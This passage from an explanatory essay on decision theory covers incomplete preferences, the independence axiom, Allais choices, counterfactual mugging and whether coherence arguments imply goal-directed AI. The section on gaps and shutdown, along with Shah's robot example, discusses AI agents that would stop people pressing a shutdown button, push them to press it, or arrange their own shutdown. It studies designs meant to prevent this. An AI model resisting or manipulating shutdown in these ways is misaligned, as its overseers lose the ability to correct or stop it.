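In practice, the evidence will usually be weaker. Bradley notes that when we see someone choose a banana over an available apple, we learn only that their preferences allowed the banana. An agent's beliefs also affect its choices, so we may not be able to tell whether it took a gamble because it liked the prize or because it overestimated the odds. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Ribeiro (2025) reports finding, with Daniel Cajueiro, that testing whether choices fit an incomplete preference becomes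 computationally hard when researchers can't select the sets of options themselves. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will appear irrational to an AI learning from her choices, because she may choose differently the next time.

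### Gaps and willingness to be shut down

The dispute matters for AI safety because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build AI agents that let people shut them down. As Benavoli and colleagues summarize the problem he wants to solve, an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get them to press it. Thornley proved that, under standard assumptions, an agent that discriminates between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

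His solution is to give the agent preferences between outcomes only when it shuts down at the same time in both. Suppose an AI running a factory can make 100 parts if it shuts down at noon and 200 if it shuts down at six. It prefers 101 parts to 100 if it shuts down at noon in both cases, so it still has a reason to work well. But it has no preference between 100 parts with shutdown at noon and 200 parts with shutdown at six, and it still has none if the 100 is raised to 101.

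Indifference would not be enough, because if the AI considered the two outcomes exactly equal, one extra part at noon would make it prefer the earlier shutdown, giving it a reason to get someone to press the button. With a preferential gap, it has no such reason. Thornley adds a principle for lotteries, which roughly requires the AI not to mind when probability moves from one shutdown time to another. The AI should then be unwilling to give anything up to make either time more likely.

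If the AI later filled these gaps, it would again have a reason to interfere with the button. Wentworth and Lorell therefore concluded that the proposal fails unless someone can get around their argument. Wentworth raised the same worry in another form in his objection to Petersen. The AI might pick a plan at the outset in which nobody presses the button, and then prevent people from pressing it. Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans is not enough to prevent this, but pointed out that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements that determine how the agent picks. Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent that meets all of those requirements would behave under Dynamic Strong Maximality.

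The bound on trammelling applies better to this design than to ordinary preference gaps. If the AI never compares outcomes with different shutdown times, its outcomes fall into separate classes, one for each time, and it can still choose the best outcome in each class.

Another commenter on Petersen's post argued that gaps can fail even if they don't close. Suppose an agent can take A or move on to a choice between B and an improved A. Petersen's rule makes it give up plain A at the start, then lets it choose either B or the improved A. An AI that could reach a better running state by first letting itself be shut down might therefore arrange its own shutdown. Petersen replied that the agent still has no reason to favour one of the two final outcomes over the other. This answers the worry about where the agent ends up, but the rule still requires it to give up plain A.

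Other designs don't depend on gaps between shutdown times. Benavoli and colleagues give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the AI's other tasks, so no amount of success at those tasks could justify evading it. The resulting preferences violate continuity instead of completeness. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the problem is as hard as Thornley's argument suggests. An agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to whether it tried to avoid receiving a shutdown order. So it could have a reason not to interfere with the button even if its preferences were complete.

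## Independence and the choice of a whole policy

An agent with complete and transitive preferences still won't maximize expected utility if it violates independence. Under this axiom, a preference between two lotteries doesn't change when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. The best-known argument for independence combines separability, which means evaluating the remaining options without regard to outcomes that are no longer possible, with a requirement to carry out the plan judged best at the start. An agent that chooses a whole policy can accept this requirement and reject separability.

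### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, studied rules that specify what an agent may do at every point of every finite decision tree. His argument depends mainly on two of its premises.

- Follow-through: the agent ends up with what it would have picked if it had chosen a complete plan at the start, however the tree spreads out its choices.
- Separability: at each point, the agent chooses as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.

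Hammond calls the first premise consequentialism and the second consistency. Other authors use "consequentialism" for the second premise, separability.

A small tree shows why the premises imply independence. With probability p, the agent reaches a choice between X and Y. Otherwise it gets Z.

1. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y. By separability, it picks X if it reaches the choice, whatever Z is.
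2. At the start, the agent has two possible plans. Planning on X gives it a lottery between X and Z, and planning on Y gives it a lottery between Y and Z, with the same probability of Z in both.
3. By follow-through, the agent does what it would have planned to do. Since it picks X, it must prefer the lottery between X and Z.

The agent's preference between X and Y did not change when each was mixed with Z, as independence requires. If the agent's choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, Hammond's theorem implies that it maximizes expected utility.

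The theorem covers completeness too. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo 2026), a summary that Hammond approved, traces this to the assumption that the rule always permits at least one option. Under this assumption, an agent that picks arbitrarily between two options it can't compare looks indifferent between them, but a small improvement to one reveals the difference. Suppose the owner of the Fabergé egg can take the egg and a dollar now, or go on to a choice between the egg alone and the album. If she chose a complete plan, she would rule out the egg alone but might pick the album, so she may go on. By separability, she may then take the egg alone, which she had ruled out. Her preferential gap therefore conflicts with Hammond's premises, as a violation of independence does.

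### The Allais choices as trees

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that lead many people to violate independence. We can picture each as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice, safer | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
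| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice, but in the second they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utilities for money fit both preferences. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of v. The first preference requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1v, so v must be below 1.1, but the second requires 0.1v > 0.11, so v must be above 1.1.

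Now suppose that the ticket holder decides only after learning whether her ticket is one of the first 89.

- First tree: tickets 1–89 pay $1 million. With tickets 90–100, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.
- Second tree: tickets 1–89 pay nothing. With tickets 90–100, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

The later choice is the same in both trees, but someone with the common preferences would plan to take the million in the first tree and to gamble in the second. If she decides only when she reaches that choice, and considers only what she can still get, she will choose the same option in both trees and so depart from her plan for one of them.

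The plan she abandons depends on how she ranks lotteries. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that it can be rational to maximize risk-weighted expected utility, which allows the Allais preferences. In one simple version, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement in utility, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. In the first choice, the certain million is worth 1 and the risky option is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. In the second, the safer option is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the riskier one 0.1² × 2 = 0.02. The rule therefore produces the common pattern. On arrival, however, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she gambles in both trees.

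This can cost her money. Suppose that before the draw in the first tree, a dealer offers to bind her to taking the million, for a fee of $1,000. She expects to gamble if she isn't bound, so she pays if she prefers the safe option strongly enough to justify the fee. Whichever ticket is drawn, she then has $1,000 less than if she had refused the offer and taken the million anyway.

### A coin toss between the two problems

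The dealer's offer works only if she prefers one option to the other on arrival. Someone could have the Allais preferences but be indifferent at that point. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) covers this case by combining the two problems. A coin toss determines which of Allais's original choices she faces. In each, the option she prefers carries a small fee and the other is free, and she pays the fee whichever choice she faces.

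Before the coin toss, she has four possible policies. Leaving out the fees, they give her the following chances.

| First choice | Second choice | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing | Value by the squaring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Riskier | 5% | 50% | 45% | 0.305 |
| Risky | Safer | 5% | 50% | 45% | 0.305 |
| Safe | Safer | 0% | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.308 |
| Risky | Riskier | 10% | 44.5% | 45.5% | 0.307 |

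The common pattern, in the top row, gives the same chances as its opposite in the second row, so she has paid the fees for nothing. Gustafsson concludes that the Allais preferences are irrational, without assuming that she has any preference between the certain million and the 10/11 gamble.

A chooser who picked a whole policy before the toss would not pay the fees. By the squaring rule, she would take the safer option both times if it were free. She would therefore turn down the riskier option in the second choice, although she would take it if that were the only choice she might face. The Allais preferences lead to a loss here because a chooser applies them to each choice separately after the toss. The two sides dispute whether this counts against the preferences or against applying them separately.

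Gustafsson's paper also shows that the small tree from Hammond's argument supports only a weak form of independence if an agent just has to avoid following a plan that is worse than another. The tree then rules out preferring X to Y while preferring the lottery between Y and Z to the one between X and Z, but it doesn't rule out preferring X to Y while being indifferent between the two lotteries. Gustafsson invents a theory on which some outcomes cancel an equal chance of a good outcome but can never make a lottery worse than neutral. An agent that follows it prefers a good outcome to a neutral one, but is indifferent between a coin toss that gives a good or a cancelling outcome and one that gives a neutral or a cancelling outcome. The theory satisfies the other three axioms and the weak form of independence, yet it isn't expected utility theory. To rule it out, Gustafsson also assumes completeness,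 transitivity, and principles about small losses and dominance.

### Whether past risks still matter

Leonard Savage, whose theorem derives probabilities from preferences, initially had the Allais preferences himself but later decided they were an error. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, recounts Savage's comparison with a man buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio raises the price to $2,228.41, which seems a trifling difference to the man until he realizes that if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Hammond likewise concludes that Allais preferences are irrational, because they lead to consequences that an agent could have foreseen it would regret.

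The comparison assumes that the rest of the package should make no difference. The economist Mark Machina rejected this assumption for risk, arguing that a risk someone has taken is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" rather than being irrelevant. A ticket holder who reaches the later choice in the second tree has already run an 89% risk of getting nothing, while in the first tree she has run no such risk.

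In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Johanna Thoma extends her objection about different standards of success with a dilemma about whether an agent can value lotteries for their own sake. "Separability" here means a condition much like independence.

If security can have value in its own right, an agent that cares enough about it might reasonably prefer a certain $10 to a coin toss between $11 and $12. Thoma argues that if such attitudes are beyond criticism, we can't defend even the principle that an agent should choose what is better however things turn out. If instead only outcomes have value in their own right, paying the dealer's fee is a clear mistake, because it leaves the ticket holder with less on every ticket. But she can avoid it by carrying out her original plan. Thoma concludes that neither view requires an agent to satisfy independence. Her answer on the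 second view relies on resolute choice, which Gustafsson considers irrational when it requires someone to act against a present preference.

### Possibilities that an observation has ruled out

When chance events come before a choice, separability means not caring about what would have happened if those events had turned out differently. Once the ticket holder learns that her ticket is between 90 and 100, she has to stop caring about what the other tickets would have paid. The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant argued in a 2022 comment that, as far as he knew, every argument for expected utility assumes or implies this condition. *On The Independence Axiom*, a recent LessWrong essay that urges readers to abandon expected utility theory, quotes and builds on his comment.

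Garrabrant rejects the assumption because he thinks that reflectively stable agents are updateless. A reflectively stable agent has no reason to change how it makes decisions. An agent that expects to abandon its best policy after some observation does, because it would do better on average if it stuck to the policy. Garrabrant doesn't expect the first very powerful machine-learning systems to be updateless, but he thinks that a system that could inspect and modify itself might quickly become so.

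The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that predicts people's choices perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. You first hear about the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, and you will never meet Omega again.

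A policy of refusing is worth nothing on average. A policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

An agent that updates on the result no longer gives any weight to heads. It sees a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing, so it refuses.

According to LessWrong's page on the problem, people generally agree that you should commit to paying if you can do so before the toss, but they disagree about what to do if you haven't. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* explains that two standard theories recommend refusing: causal decision theory, which considers only what an act causes, and evidential decision theory, which considers what an act is evidence for. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends paying. An agent following it evaluates policies using the probabilities it had before its observations, then carries out the best one.

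The best policy depends on those initial probabilities. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If p is the probability of meeting this being instead of Omega, paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) dollars on average, and refusing is worth 10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about a third. An updateless agent therefore needs good reasons for its initial probabilities, because it will not revise them after later observations.

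In a symmetric variant, Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 on either result, while one that updates and refuses gets nothing. Here the refusing policy is dominated, so its defenders can't say that the payer just had bad luck with the coin.

### Why paying Omega is compatible with independence

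These examples count against updating but not against expected utility, because the $4,950 is an expected value and Dai's theory selects the policy with the highest expected utility.

A payer doesn't violate independence by preferring the policy of handing over $100 on tails, even though keeping the money is better once the coin has landed tails. Each policy is a mixture of what happens on heads and what happens on tails, and independence only applies if the other part of the mixture stays the same. Here that part changes, because heads brings $10,000 under the policy of paying and nothing under the policy of refusing.

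The case therefore removes one reason to accept independence, but it doesn't refute the axiom. It also weakens Gustafsson's reply to Thoma that her two standards never conflict for an agent that satisfies expected utility theory. In counterfactual mugging, the best policy at the start is to pay, but the best choice among the remaining options is to refuse, even for an agent that satisfies all four axioms.

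Hammond's theorem still holds, because what happens on one branch of his trees never depends on what the agent would choose on another. A defender of independence could therefore keep separability for ordinary trees and give it up only when someone is predicting the agent's choices. The Allais trees are ordinary in this sense, since the ticket holder's choice with ticket 95 has no effect on what ticket 20 would have paid. To justify her preferences, she has to care about the other tickets even though her policy doesn't affect them.

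### Fairness between possible worlds

Garrabrant gives an example of someone who might care in this way. Alice and Bob, a married couple, are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options.

But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would like California much better than Boston or Atlanta, while Alice likes it about as much as Boston. If he gets the offer, they will go there. Since Bob does so well in that case, they decide it would be fair to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get the offer.

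The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer an 80% chance of California with Atlanta otherwise to the same chance of California with Boston otherwise. These preferences violate independence. We can reproduce the pattern with illustrative utilities.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose the couple rank lotteries by multiplying Alice's average utility by Bob's, which favours options that leave neither of them badly off. Without the possible job offer in California, Boston scores 2 × 4 = 8 and Atlanta scores 4 × 1 = 4. With it, planning on Atlanta gives Alice an average of 2.4 and Bob 8.2, which scores 19.68, while planning on Boston gives them 2 and 8.8, which scores 17.6. If they added their utilities instead, they would satisfy independence and choose Boston both times.

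The multiplication rule is a simple case of what Garrabrant calls geometric rationality. An agent that follows it can strictly prefer a lottery to every outcome the lottery might produce. With these numbers, a 5/6 chance of Boston and a 1/6 chance of Atlanta scores about 8.17, which is higher than the score for Boston with certainty. No agent that satisfies the four axioms has a preference like this.

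Someone might try to exploit the couple by waiting until Bob fails to get the offer and then charging them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. They would refuse, because they are updateless and still take into account how well Bob would have done with the job. They would have paid if California had never been a possibility. Garrabrant adds that they could behave the same way without having planned for the loss of the offer, by working out what they would have chosen in advance and doing that.

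This may not be fair to Bob. If they move to Atlanta, he never receives the benefit that is supposed to compensate him. He loses both California and Boston, while Alice gets her favourite city. The couple's reasoning makes sense if fairness depends on the prospects they had before they heard about the job, but if it depends on how their lives actually go, Bob has a good case for Boston.

Garrabrant also assumes that Alice can't compensate Bob efficiently in some other way. If she could, they might do better to choose the city with the greater total benefit and share the gains. He applies the example to individuals too, because one person's different kinds of preferences can conflict as Alice's and Bob's do. He concludes only that a rational agent need not have a utility function, and accepts that it may have one. An updateless agent could start with any complete ranking of lotteries, including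 one that violates independence, and pick the policy that leads to the lottery it ranks highest.

### One choice with nothing to be consistent with

Nesov went further in reply to Garrabrant, arguing that coherence requires several decisions to be consistent with each other, but an updateless agent makes only one decision, its choice of policy. We could ask what the agent would have chosen if most of its policies had been unavailable. Nesov answered that this would be a different situation, which the agent never faces.

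The couple's case partly supports this, because their inconsistency appears only when we compare the two problems. If they face only the problem with the job offer, we can describe them as maximizing a sum that counts Alice's utility twice. Atlanta then scores 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 and Boston 2 × 2 + 4 = 8. But they would choose Boston if California were never a possibility, and that choice maximizes a weighted sum only if Alice's utility counts less than 1.5 times as much as Bob's.

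If the couple could randomize and chose a single policy covering every situation they might face, their best policy would be one that couldn't be improved for either of them without making the other worse off. By the same reasoning as in the complete class theorem, such a policy maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, so expected utility would describe what they did. But the weights would depend on which policies were available, so we couldn't use them to work out what the couple would have done with different options.

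Nesov doesn't regard this as a victory for updatelessness, because he thinks some kind of coherence between an agent's actions is a natural principle that a decision theory should have a place for. In his view, expected utility theory relies on unjustified updating and updatelessness has no account of coherence, so he concluded that "expected utility is no more a mistake than updatelessness". Garrabrant agreed that the updateless approach gives us little reason to talk about coherence, but he took this as further evidence that intelligent agents need not converge on having utility functions.

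### Fallenstein's defence for a chooser of complete plans

Benja Fallenstein had already defended independence in 2012 for an agent that chooses a complete plan. She imagined a perfect reasoner that picks the best lookup table, where each table lists what it would do in every possible situation. Since the reasoner makes only one choice, the defence doesn't depend on what it would prefer later.

In Fallenstein's example, Omega invites you to bet on a coin. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and an incorrect bet on either wins $1. There is a 3% chance that Omega will be away, in which case it cancels the game and sends you a book. You would bet on heads if you knew that Omega would be there, and you wouldn't care how you had bet if you knew that it would be away. Betting on heads is therefore better in the first case and just as good in the second, so you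 should do it.

Fallenstein compares this to a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave its probability unchanged, you should already consider the hypothesis more likely than you do. Likewise, if one result would make an option more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find the option more attractive than you do.

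Fallenstein's argument implies that Alice and Bob should choose Boston. Their choice between Atlanta and Boston matters only if Bob doesn't get the job, and Boston is better when they consider that case alone. The couple would object to considering that case alone, because they think the value of Boston depends on how well Bob might have done. So the argument avoids assumptions about what an agent does later, but it still evaluates each possibility independently of the others.

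Fallenstein thinks an agent's goals should concern features of the world, and the probability that something else might have happened isn't one. She discusses a parent who has one old car to give to either of two children and would rather toss a coin than simply choose. The parent could instead ask the children's eccentric old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better. Even if the parent considers either answer equally likely, this method may not seem as fair. So the parent must care about more than each child having a 50% chance. Fallenstein would include the use of a coin in the description of the outcome, which makes the preference for a coin toss compatible with independence.

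This answer works better for the car than for Alice and Bob, who care about how good each person's prospects were, not about a method of choosing. It also doesn't show that caring about prospects is a mistake. In Thoma's example, someone tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy. They could add free extra candy to the prize, but only if the friend on the left wins. They may decline because the addition would make the friends' prospects unequal. Fallenstein would consider this a confusion about what the person really values, while Garrabrant would allow it as a preference between policies.

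### The dispute over *On The Independence Axiom*

*On The Independence Axiom* compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before discovering that geometries without it could be consistent. The essay is correct in its main logical point, that an agent can keep follow-through, reject separability, and avoid money pumps without satisfying independence.

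Thornley, who himself rejects the coherence argument, made four criticisms in the comments. First, sophisticated choosers can be money-pumped, as the ticket holder's payment to the dealer illustrates. The essay had said they couldn't, and the author added a correction. Second, the essay cited several theories that relax independence as evidence that the axiom is too strong, but two of them, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, describe how people behave. Buchak, however, defends a version of the first as a standard of rationality. Third, the essay didn't address Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice. Fourth, people may have the Allais preferences because they would be especially disappointed to miss a near-certain million, in which case the outcomes differ and nobody has violated independence.

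The author answered the third criticism with ergodicity economics, an approach that Ole Peters and his collaborators developed. Under this approach, an agent should maximize the long-run growth rate of its wealth. Suppose a repeated coin toss either doubles your wealth or cuts it to 40%. Your expected wealth rises by 20% a round, but one win and one loss leave you with 80% of what you had. Over many rounds, your wealth will almost certainly shrink by an average of about 11% a round. An agent that maximizes growth therefore refuses the bet. According to the author, such an agent wants the same thing throughout, so it never has to act against its current preference to carry out its plan.

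But an agent can refuse this bet and still satisfy independence. One commenter pointed out that someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth also refuses it. The author replied that the two agents differ when gains add to wealth instead of multiplying it. Ergodicity economics then recommends judging a bet by its average payoff, so its ranking of two gambles could depend on which process they are part of, which would violate independence. The commenter answered that the two agents behave almost identically when additive bets are small. When such bets are large, ignoring risk can ruin someone, so it is a poor way to grow wealth.

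Another commenter noticed that the essay's defence of the Allais preferences supports the opposite preferences. The defence is that people can afford to take more risk when the part common to both options provides a safety net. But people choose the safe option in Allais's first choice, where tickets 1–89 provide a million dollars, and take the risk in the second, where those tickets pay nothing.

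Dai's comment was about what a replacement would look like. Updateless decision theory came partly from asking what happens without independence. In 2009 Dai argued that the axiom fails for uncertainty about one's own place in the world, such as which of several identical copies one is. Nesov then extended the point to other kinds of uncertainty, and Dai wrote up updateless decision theory two months later. That version still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. Dai called this a "temporary placeholder" until someone found the right way to handle such uncertainty, and commented on the essay that the problem was still open as far as Dai knew.

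## What preferences are about, and whether a preference ordering describes an agent

Fallenstein defended the independence axiom by counting the use of a coin as part of the outcome. A defender of any axiom can do something similar, because expected utility theory doesn't limit what an outcome may include. But if an outcome can include everything that ever happens, then every policy maximizes expected utility for some utility function, and the coherence argument's conclusion applies even to objects such as rocks.

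### A utility function for every policy

Let an outcome be a whole history, meaning everything the agent observes and does from beginning to end. For any policy that selects one action in each situation, we can then define a utility function as follows.

U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one the policy selects at that point, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy always produces a history that fits the policy, however chance events turn out, so its expected utility is 1. No policy can do better, because no history has a utility above 1. An agent that departs from the policy in even one situation it has some chance of reaching has a lower expected utility.

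Shah used a construction like this in 2018 to argue that coherence arguments can't show that an AI will have goals. Shah's version gives the agent a point for every step that fits the policy, so an agent can sometimes score more by departing from the policy. Suppose the policy drives a robot off a cliff at step 3. Following it earns three points, but stopping once at the edge and then following the policy for ten more steps earns twelve. A small correction fixes this by giving the agent no more points once it departs from the policy.

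Shah's main example is a robot that only twitches, perhaps because someone has connected its motors to a random number generator. A robot that tries to twitch as much as possible might be dangerous, since it would have a reason to collect spare parts and stop people from switching it off. Shah's robot just twitches until it breaks. The utility function that describes it gives a utility of 1 to whatever it does, including breaking on the day it breaks. Both robots maximize expected utility, so knowing that a machine does this doesn't tell us which kind it is.

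The same construction weakens the common worry that a slightly wrong utility function would be disastrous. If we change the utility from 0 to 1 for one history in which somebody stubs a toe, the function is slightly wrong, but nothing terrible follows. Shah thinks the worry makes sense only for utility functions about broad features of the world, such as whether people's experiences reflect reality, and an agent with such a function already has a goal.

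In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts the robot example but argues that we should ask when it is a good idea to model something as maximizing expected utility. In Fernandez's view, if it is a good idea for you to model an agent this way, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you. We can't write down the robot's utility function until we know every twitch, so the function doesn't help us predict any of them. But even if we don't know any of a strong chess program's moves in advance, we can predict that it will probably beat us, just by assuming that it prefers winning.

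This reply is convincing about usefulness, but it changes the argument. Shah agrees that an agent that cares about something simple is likely to behave as if it has a goal, but objects that assuming the agent cares about something simple already assumes a goal, which the axioms don't supply.

According to Shah, the axioms make it possible to describe an agent's choices briefly. With 1,000 outcomes, there are 499,500 pairs to compare, but if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, a ranked list of the 1,000 outcomes covers every pair. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the agent satisfies all four axioms, 1,000 numbers are enough to describe its preferences among the lotteries too. The twitching robot's utility function doesn't shorten the description, because it needs an entry for every history.

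### Moments, endings and histories

One way to give the theory more content is to limit what the agent can care about. The traveller who pays to go from San Francisco to Berkeley, then to San Jose, then back illustrates three possibilities.

| What the traveller values | Example | Is paying for the circuit a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The state at each moment, added up over time | Spending each day in a pleasant city | Yes |
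| Only the final state | Being in Berkeley with plenty of money on 1 January | Yes |
| The whole history | Having made a round trip | Only if the trip itself doesn't matter to her |

Suppose each day in a city has a fixed value to her, and she can go directly to any city or stay where she is. Over a full circuit, she gets the average value of the three cities per day and pays three fares in total. If she went straight to the best city and stayed there, she would get at least as much value each day and pay at most one fare, so no set of values for the cities makes the circuit her best policy. If only the final state matters, as in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, the circuit is a mistake because it leaves her where she started with less money. But if she values whole histories, the circuit may not be a mistake, because she may like round trips.

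Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), argues that we can't avoid the problem by insisting that preferences be about states, because many sensible goals are about histories. Suppose an author wants to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. The world at any single moment doesn't contain enough information to show whether the author has succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be missing or false. Ngo credits Shah with another example, a musician who wants to play a great song from start to finish and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People who care about keeping to moral rules also care about what they do along the way, not just how things end up.

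Ngo knows of no coherence theorem that says an agent's utility function must be about states, and no compelling argument that advanced AI will care about states instead of histories. The three possibilities in the table therefore involve a tradeoff. Preferences about states can be inconsistent in ways we can detect, but they leave out some reasonable goals. Preferences about histories can include those goals, but they can also include a preference for every twitch of Shah's robot.

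### Losing money or enjoying the trip

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a related problem in *a confusion about preference orderings*. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and these states include everything it cares about. If it moves from A to B to C and back to A, everything it cares about is the same as when it started. It could therefore repeat the cycle 10,000 times without losing anything by its own standards.

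To turn this into a loss, we have to include money in the states. If each move costs $1, an agent that starts at A with $10 returns to A with $7, which it likes less. Like the traveller, an agent that can plan will foresee this. It might stop at B or at C, and nostalgebraist points out that the preferences don't determine which it should do.

A preference is different from a tendency to move, even when an agent's moves don't form a circle. Suppose an agent prefers C to A and A to B, but can get from A to C only by going through B. A sensible agent at A goes to B, even though it prefers A. If we defined its preferences by its moves, they would change whenever it found a new route to something it had always wanted.

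Planning doesn't remove every risk. A commenter on the post imagines a diner with circular preferences between three pizzas who cares only about which pizza she eats and how much money she has left. After she orders, the waiter rolls a die. On a six, she can pay $1 to switch to the pizza she prefers to her current one, and he rolls again. On any other number, the kitchen starts cooking. Each switch is probably the last, so it seems worth making. But if the first three rolls are all sixes, which has a 1 in 216 chance of happening, she will have paid $3 to return to the pizza she first ordered.

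Another commenter defended the standard theory by saying that preferences are, strictly speaking, about complete histories of the world. An agent that happily pays to go round the circle forever likes that history, which isn't irrational. In practice, we group histories together and ignore differences the agent doesn't care about, such as what the universe was like five billion years ago.

nostalgebraist didn't accept this. Money pumps assume that an agent makes several decisions using preferences that stay the same, or at least change only in a specified way. If decision theory were really about complete histories, people would have dismissed these arguments long ago as a misunderstanding. Nobody ever chooses between two complete descriptions of the rest of their life, and an agent whose tastes changed completely at every moment could still have a consistent ranking of histories. On this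 reading, nostalgebraist argued, the theory has almost nothing to say about actual decisions.

The commenter replied with an example of someone who likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays. She pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday, and she gets what she wants each time. Suppose instead that for next Monday she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. She has a ticket for a red shirt, swaps it for a yellow ticket, swaps that for a green one, and pays $1 to get the red ticket back. She will wear the same shirt on Monday as she would have without the swaps, but she has a dollar less. Her preferences can be about histories and still be circular, as long as the swaps themselves don't matter to her.

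By the same reasoning, enjoying the circuit between A, B and C doesn't protect an agent from every money pump. We could offer it choices about which circuits it will make next year, and exploit it if its preferences between those circuits are cyclic.

The shirt example shows that money pumps can work on people with ordinary preferences. But the commenter agreed that the pumps depend on substantive assumptions about what an agent cares about, which supports nostalgebraist's complaint that discussions of money pumps leave these assumptions unstated. We can usually ask a person whether she enjoys swapping tickets, but for an unfamiliar AI system we would need separate evidence that it doesn't care about the trades themselves.

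### Redescribing outcomes to save an axiom

When someone's choices seem to violate an axiom, a defender of the axiom can say that we have described the outcomes too crudely. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines this defence in three well-known cases. One is the Allais choices. In another, from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple if there are two. Adding an apple seems to reverse the guest's preference between an apple and nothing, unless we treat taking the last apple as a different outcome from taking one of two. In the third, from Daniel Ellsberg, people would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on a draw from an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins.

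To see how redescription affects independence, suppose a woman prefers £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £45, but prefers a 20% chance of £45 to a 25% chance of £30. Like the Allais choices, these preferences violate independence, and no assignment of utilities to amounts of money alone fits both.

Suppose she would be especially upset to get nothing after turning down a guaranteed £30. We can count this as a separate outcome with a utility of −1. Let getting nothing in any other case have a utility of 0, £30 a utility of 1 and £45 a utility of 1.4.

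- Certain £30 against an 80% chance of £45: the certain £30 is worth 1, and the gamble is worth 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.92.
- A 25% chance of £30 against a 20% chance of £45: the chance of £30 is worth 0.25, and the chance of £45 is worth 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28.

Her preferences now fit expected utility theory. The redescription also protects her from paying someone to hold her to a plan. Suppose she has a 75% chance of getting nothing, and otherwise she chooses between a certain £30 and an 80% chance of £45. Gambling at that point would mean turning down a certain £30, so she plans to take the £30 and still wants to when the time comes.

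How much the theory predicts depends on how freely we can redescribe outcomes. If the disappointment always has a utility of −1, the theory makes a new prediction. She should give up a guaranteed £30 for a chance of £45 only if that chance is above 5/6, or about 83%. If we can instead choose a new level of disappointment for every gamble, the theory can fit any choices she makes, so it predicts nothing.

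Schwarz would keep the simple rule of maximizing expected utility and restrict the utility function, as the fixed level of disappointment does here. He notes that Buchak's theory of risk can be put in this form, but that Mongin and Baccelli consider it "utterly unpractical" to develop models of regret this way. He concedes that for some purposes it may be more convenient to define utility over money and goods alone and change the rule instead. He thinks it is unfortunate that people call both projects "expected utility theory".

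Redescription creates another problem, because the axioms apply to every lottery over the outcomes, including lotteries that nobody could offer. For instance, completeness requires the woman to rank a gamble that might give her "nothing after turning down a certain £30" even when there is no certain £30 to turn down. In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier calls such preferences impractical and says that no behaviour could reveal them. He worries that describing outcomes finely enough to rescue every axiom could make the axioms trivial. His remedy is to ask people whether they had those distinctions in mind when they chose, and to count them as inconsistent if they say no.

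### Finding an inconsistency in behaviour

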